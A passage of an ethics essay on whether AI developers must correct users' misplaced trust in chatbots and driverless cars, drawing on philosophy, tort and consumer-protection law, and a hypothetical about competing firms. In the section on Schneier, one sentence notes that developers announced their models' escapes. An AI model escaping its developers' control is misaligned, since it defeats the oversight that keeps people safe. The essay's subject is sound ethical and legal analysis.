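The case is hardest when the developer has made no claims about safety and hasn't trained its model to flatter. It sells a good product, its customers conclude on their own that the product is safe, and it profits from their mistake. Prevailing moral theories strongly condemn false assertion, as Alexander and Sherwin (2003) observe, but they agree much less about whether silence is wrong.

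Philosophers have long disagreed about whether sellers must volunteer what they know. Cicero described a merchant who brings grain to Rhodes during a famine and knows that more ships are on the way. If he tells the Rhodians, the price will fall. The Stoic Diogenes of Babylon held that a seller must declare defects where the law requires it and may otherwise say nothing. His pupil Antipater held that the merchant must tell them, and Cicero agreed.

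Modern writers on business ethics disagree in a similar way. In 1988 James Ebejer and Michael Morden argued that a seller should disclose whatever is relevant to the buyer's decision. Thomas Carson objected in 2001 that this goes too far, since a salesperson would have to mention that the shop across the road charges less. He proposed that sellers need only warn buyers of hazards, refrain from lying and deception, answer questions about the product, and avoid steering buyers towards purchases that the seller has reason to think will harm them. Carson based these obligations on the golden rule, because no seller would want a danger hidden from him when he is the buyer.

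The Rhodians who overpay still get sound grain, but the man who trusts the wrong answer may end up in hospital. Even Carson's moderate view requires the developer to warn him. The developer need not, however, mention a rival assistant that is better at spreadsheets.

Few developers are silent about their models. They publish high scores in medicine and coding, and praise can mislead by what it leaves out. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials had written glowing references for a former colleague and left out complaints of sexual misconduct. Another school hired him, and a 13-year-old student alleged that he molested her there. The California Supreme Court held that the officials would not have been liable merely for keeping silent, but once they praised him, they could not omit facts that made the praise misleading when someone might foreseeably be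 injured.

The court found that the letters' writers owed the student a duty even though she had never seen the letters. This fills a gap in the argument from expectations. Van Roojen observes in *Scanlon's Promising Proposal and the Right Kind of Reasons to Believe* that an obligation of Scanlon's kind is owed to the person whose expectations somebody raised. The two people standing beside the parked car in Key Largo had no expectations about Autopilot, so a carmaker's obligation to people like them has to rest on the ordinary duty not to put others in danger.

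A product's design can raise expectations too. In *AI and Trust*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that companies choose to make AI seem human because they profit when customers mistake a service for a friend. The experiments on chatbots only partly support him, since a friendly tone had little effect on trust. But a developer that favours long explanations, knowing that they make wrong answers more convincing, has helped to cause users' unwarranted trust.

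A few developers may have done nothing to encourage the belief. They owe users less, but probably still owe them something. A shopkeeper who sells an extension lead and hears the customer say he'll run it into the bathroom should speak up, even though she didn't give him the idea. Her obligation depends on the danger being serious, on her knowing about the mistake, and on a few words being enough to correct it. She has no such obligation if he merely overestimates how long the lead will last.

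### Whether the trust is really too high

An opponent of this duty can deny that users expect too much of AI. Most respondents in Gillespie and colleagues' survey were wary of AI, and surveys haven't shown that frequent users trust it too much. A developer that tried to lower trust in general would be acting on weak evidence and could easily lower it too far.

The evidence is much better for particular beliefs, such as George McGee's belief that his Tesla would stop for a parked car. A developer can show that such a belief is false, find out roughly how many customers hold it, and correct it without saying anything about AI in general. The argument therefore supports a duty to correct specific, dangerous errors, but gives little support to a duty to make people more suspicious of AI overall.

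Lowering trust can also do harm. Suppose 1,000 people with a worrying symptom consult an assistant. It persuades 50 to seek urgent care they would otherwise have put off, and it falsely reassures ten who would otherwise have gone. The developer adds a frightening notice, and 30% of users leave. If those who leave are typical, 15 people now miss the urgent care they needed. Even if the remaining users become so careful that none of the ten comes to harm, the notice has harmed more people than it has helped.

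These figures are invented, but the risk is real for anyone without a doctor to turn to, and it affects how a developer should correct the error. An assistant can ask the man what other medicines he takes, and tell him to call a pharmacist when he mentions warfarin, without frightening anyone away from asking about a cough.

### "Adults were warned in the terms"

Developers can say that they already tell users, in their terms of service, to check important answers, and that adults who ignore this advice are responsible for doing so. Users do bear some responsibility, as McGee did when the jury assigned him two-thirds of the blame. But Baier's discussion of contracts shows how little such terms can achieve. When she lets a plumber into her basement, she counts on him to do whatever is necessary and safe to clear the drains. She could not list the methods he may use in a contract unless she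 were a competent plumber herself. The man asking about drug interactions is in the same position. If the terms require him to verify anything important, he has to decide which answers are important, and he asked the assistant because he didn't know enough about the subject.

*A Wrong Turn* (2018) criticises American courts for accepting a similar appeal to the victim's carelessness. Someone who commits fraud there can escape liability by persuading the court that a reasonable person would not have believed him. According to the article, no other common-law country has this rule, which lets fraudsters prey on the vulnerable even though a small child understands that exploiting someone's gullibility is wrong. The comparison is limited, because a developer that puts an honest warning in its terms isn't committing fraud. But it does show that a user's carelessness doesn't by itself excuse a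 company that relied on it.

A warning counts as a correction only if the developer has reason to think people take it in. Companies closely measure how many visitors notice a subscription button, and they could do the same for a warning about blood thinners.

A related objection is that warnings don't work, so nobody can be obliged to give them. Some warnings do work, as the experiments with hedged answers showed. Even if none did, Scanlon's principle would still require other reasonable steps to prevent the loss. Tesla, for example, could have locked McGee out of Autopilot for longer. If a developer finds that its users ignore every warning, it must change the product or limit what the product will do.

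### The lone honest firm

Honesty about an assistant's failures may cost a developer much more if it acts alone than if the whole industry does the same. Suppose two rival assistants each earn $100 million a year. If only one developer tells its customers about the dangerous combinations its assistant misses, a fifth of its customers switch to the rival, so its revenue falls to $80 million and the rival's rises to $120 million. If both tell their customers, a few people stop using assistants and each company earns $95 million.

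A rule that bound both companies would cut the cost of honesty from $20 million to $5 million. It would benefit their customers, but the companies would have no reason to agree to it on their own, because they earn most when both keep quiet.

Some evidence suggests that this pressure is real. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Defense Department cut its use of Claude in a dispute with Anthropic, and that OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks hours later. But a government buyer is a poor guide to what consumers would do. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon feared that competition could eventually push even a careful company into accepting greater risks, but did not accuse Anthropic of cutting corners on safety now.

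Customers could in principle reward honest firms, but they have little information about which firms are honest. eWeek reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic a C+, the highest overall grade in its summer index, and OpenAI a C. The grades cover the companies' policies and disclosures and don't certify that any model is safe, so they wouldn't help a customer choose an assistant.

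Competition can't excuse a false claim, any more than a butcher can sell spoiled meat because the butcher next door does. It is a stronger objection to requiring companies to volunteer bad news, because the argument for that requirement depended on disclosure costing little. A company that stands to lose a fifth of its revenue still has to prevent grave injuries it can foresee, but it can fairly complain if nobody makes its rivals do the same.

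Schneier concludes that governments have to intervene. He distinguishes trust in a friend, which rests on knowing her character, from trust between strangers, which rests mostly on laws and security technology. People who eat at a fast-food restaurant, for example, know nothing about the cooks and rely on health codes. He thinks the market will not make AI trustworthy in this way because deceiving and spying on customers is too profitable. He wants transparency and safety laws that apply to the companies, not to the AI, with penalties large enough to change behaviour. He also wants publicly owned models, and he would make those who control AI assistants fiduciaries, legally obliged to act in the client's interest as doctors and lawyers are. This duty would go well beyond correcting errors, since they would breach it if their assistant recommended a perfectly good hotel because the hotel had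 paid for the recommendation.

Schneier's claim that corporations are exactly "as immoral as the law and their reputations let them get away with" is too sweeping to prove. Anthropic and OpenAI announced their models' escapes, for example, though they may have been protecting their reputations. Regulators also depend on companies for facts, as NHTSA found when it tried to calculate a crash rate for Autopilot. But Schneier's argument doesn't depend on this claim, because his example of the two assistants works even if both developers would prefer to be honest.

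### What the law requires

American product liability law comes closest to a duty to deflate. A manufacturer must warn of foreseeable risks that aren't obvious if a reasonable warning would have reduced them. Many states also recognise a duty to warn after the sale. Under the influential *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, this duty arises when the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, can identify the people affected, can assume they are unaware of it, and can warn them effectively, and when the risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning them. The moral argument has nearly the same premises, but it adds that the developer caused the mistaken belief or profited from it, which the law doesn't require of the seller.

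It is less clear that the duty covers a chatbot's answers. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on a mushroom encyclopedia and ate poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a claim against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, but only to the extent that it concerned the app's design rather than the ideas the app expressed. The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software but not information itself. A user harmed by a wrong answer about ibuprofen would have to argue that the answer came from a defective product.

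Liability also depends on the type of loss. *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract* (2011) discusses a search engine that misdated a news story, which cost investors money. Almost every American state bars negligence claims over purely financial losses, but similar carelessness that injured as many people would lead to mass litigation. It is therefore harder to sue over bad pension advice, even if it ruins the customer, than over bad advice about a drug.

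The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choice. Fine print doesn't necessarily correct a misleading headline. In 1984, the FTC considered pure silence in a case about International Harvester tractors. The company had known for years that hot fuel could spurt out when a driver removed the fuel cap, but had not adequately warned its customers. The FTC decided that this was unfair but not deceptive, since the company had said nothing to suggest that the tractors were free of the hazard. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that other benefits don't outweigh. That reasoning would fit a developer that said nothing false but failed to warn users of a danger it knew about.

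In 1975 the FTC ordered the maker of Listerine to correct a false belief about its product. The company had advertised the mouthwash for decades as protection against colds, and the order required its next $10 million of advertising to say that Listerine does not prevent them. A court upheld most of the order. The company had created the belief with its own false claims, so the case is no precedent for making companies correct mistakes that customers make on their own.

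In 2016, the US Congress exempted some clinical software from regulation as a medical device, provided that health professionals can review the basis for a recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on the software. In its 2022 guidance, the Food and Drug Administration named automation bias as a concern, especially when software gives a single answer or advises in an emergency. The agency relaxed its position on single recommendations in a January 2026 revision. The exemption relies on doctors to catch errors when they can see the software's reasons, but Chanda and colleagues' results make it doubtful that they will. The exemption doesn't cover software for patients, but a general-purpose assistant may escape the device rules altogether if its developer doesn't intend it for medical use, even when many people use it that way.

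The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws to mention automation bias. Providers of "high-risk" systems must supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

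Even when they apply, the instructions will go to organisations that use a system professionally, such as hospitals and employers. A general assistant on a private phone is not normally high-risk. The Act entitles the man to know that he is talking to an AI, but he already knew that.

### Three firms

Imagine a company that sells a general assistant and never mentions health. The company knows from its records that thousands of people act on the assistant's drug advice, and from its own tests that the assistant misses one in ten dangerous drug combinations. Whether or not any law requires it, the company has a moral duty to correct those users' trust, because the danger is serious, the users can't see it, and the assistant could easily ask what other medicines they take. The company could also make the assistant better at spotting dangerous combinations, which would leave less to correct.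 A hobbyist who released the same model for download, and has no records of its use, would owe users much less.

A second company publishes an accurate report that nobody reads. Real reports can be very long, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) says the one Anthropic published in August ran to 186 pages. The company has been honest, but by O'Neill's standard it hasn't given the man anything he can assess before he takes a tablet. Baier's test helps to judge the company's motives. The company is depending on its customers' ignorance if it put the finding about drug combinations on page 140 in the hope that nobody would get that far, but not if it would be glad to see the finding in a newspaper headline. Whatever its motives, it still owes users the one sentence that concerns them when they ask.

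The third company runs driverless taxis that are safer than most people believe. It has no excess trust to deflate, even if some passengers trust the cars only because they like the voice, since the truth would reassure them further. It may want to raise everyone else's trust, and people who switch from driving to its taxis might be safer. But a company that gains from being believed is a poor judge of its own record, so it should publish crash data that outsiders can check. Even if the cars are safe on average, passengers may be wrong about a particular feature. If parents assume that the car will notice when a child unfastens a seat belt, and it won't, the company has to tell them.
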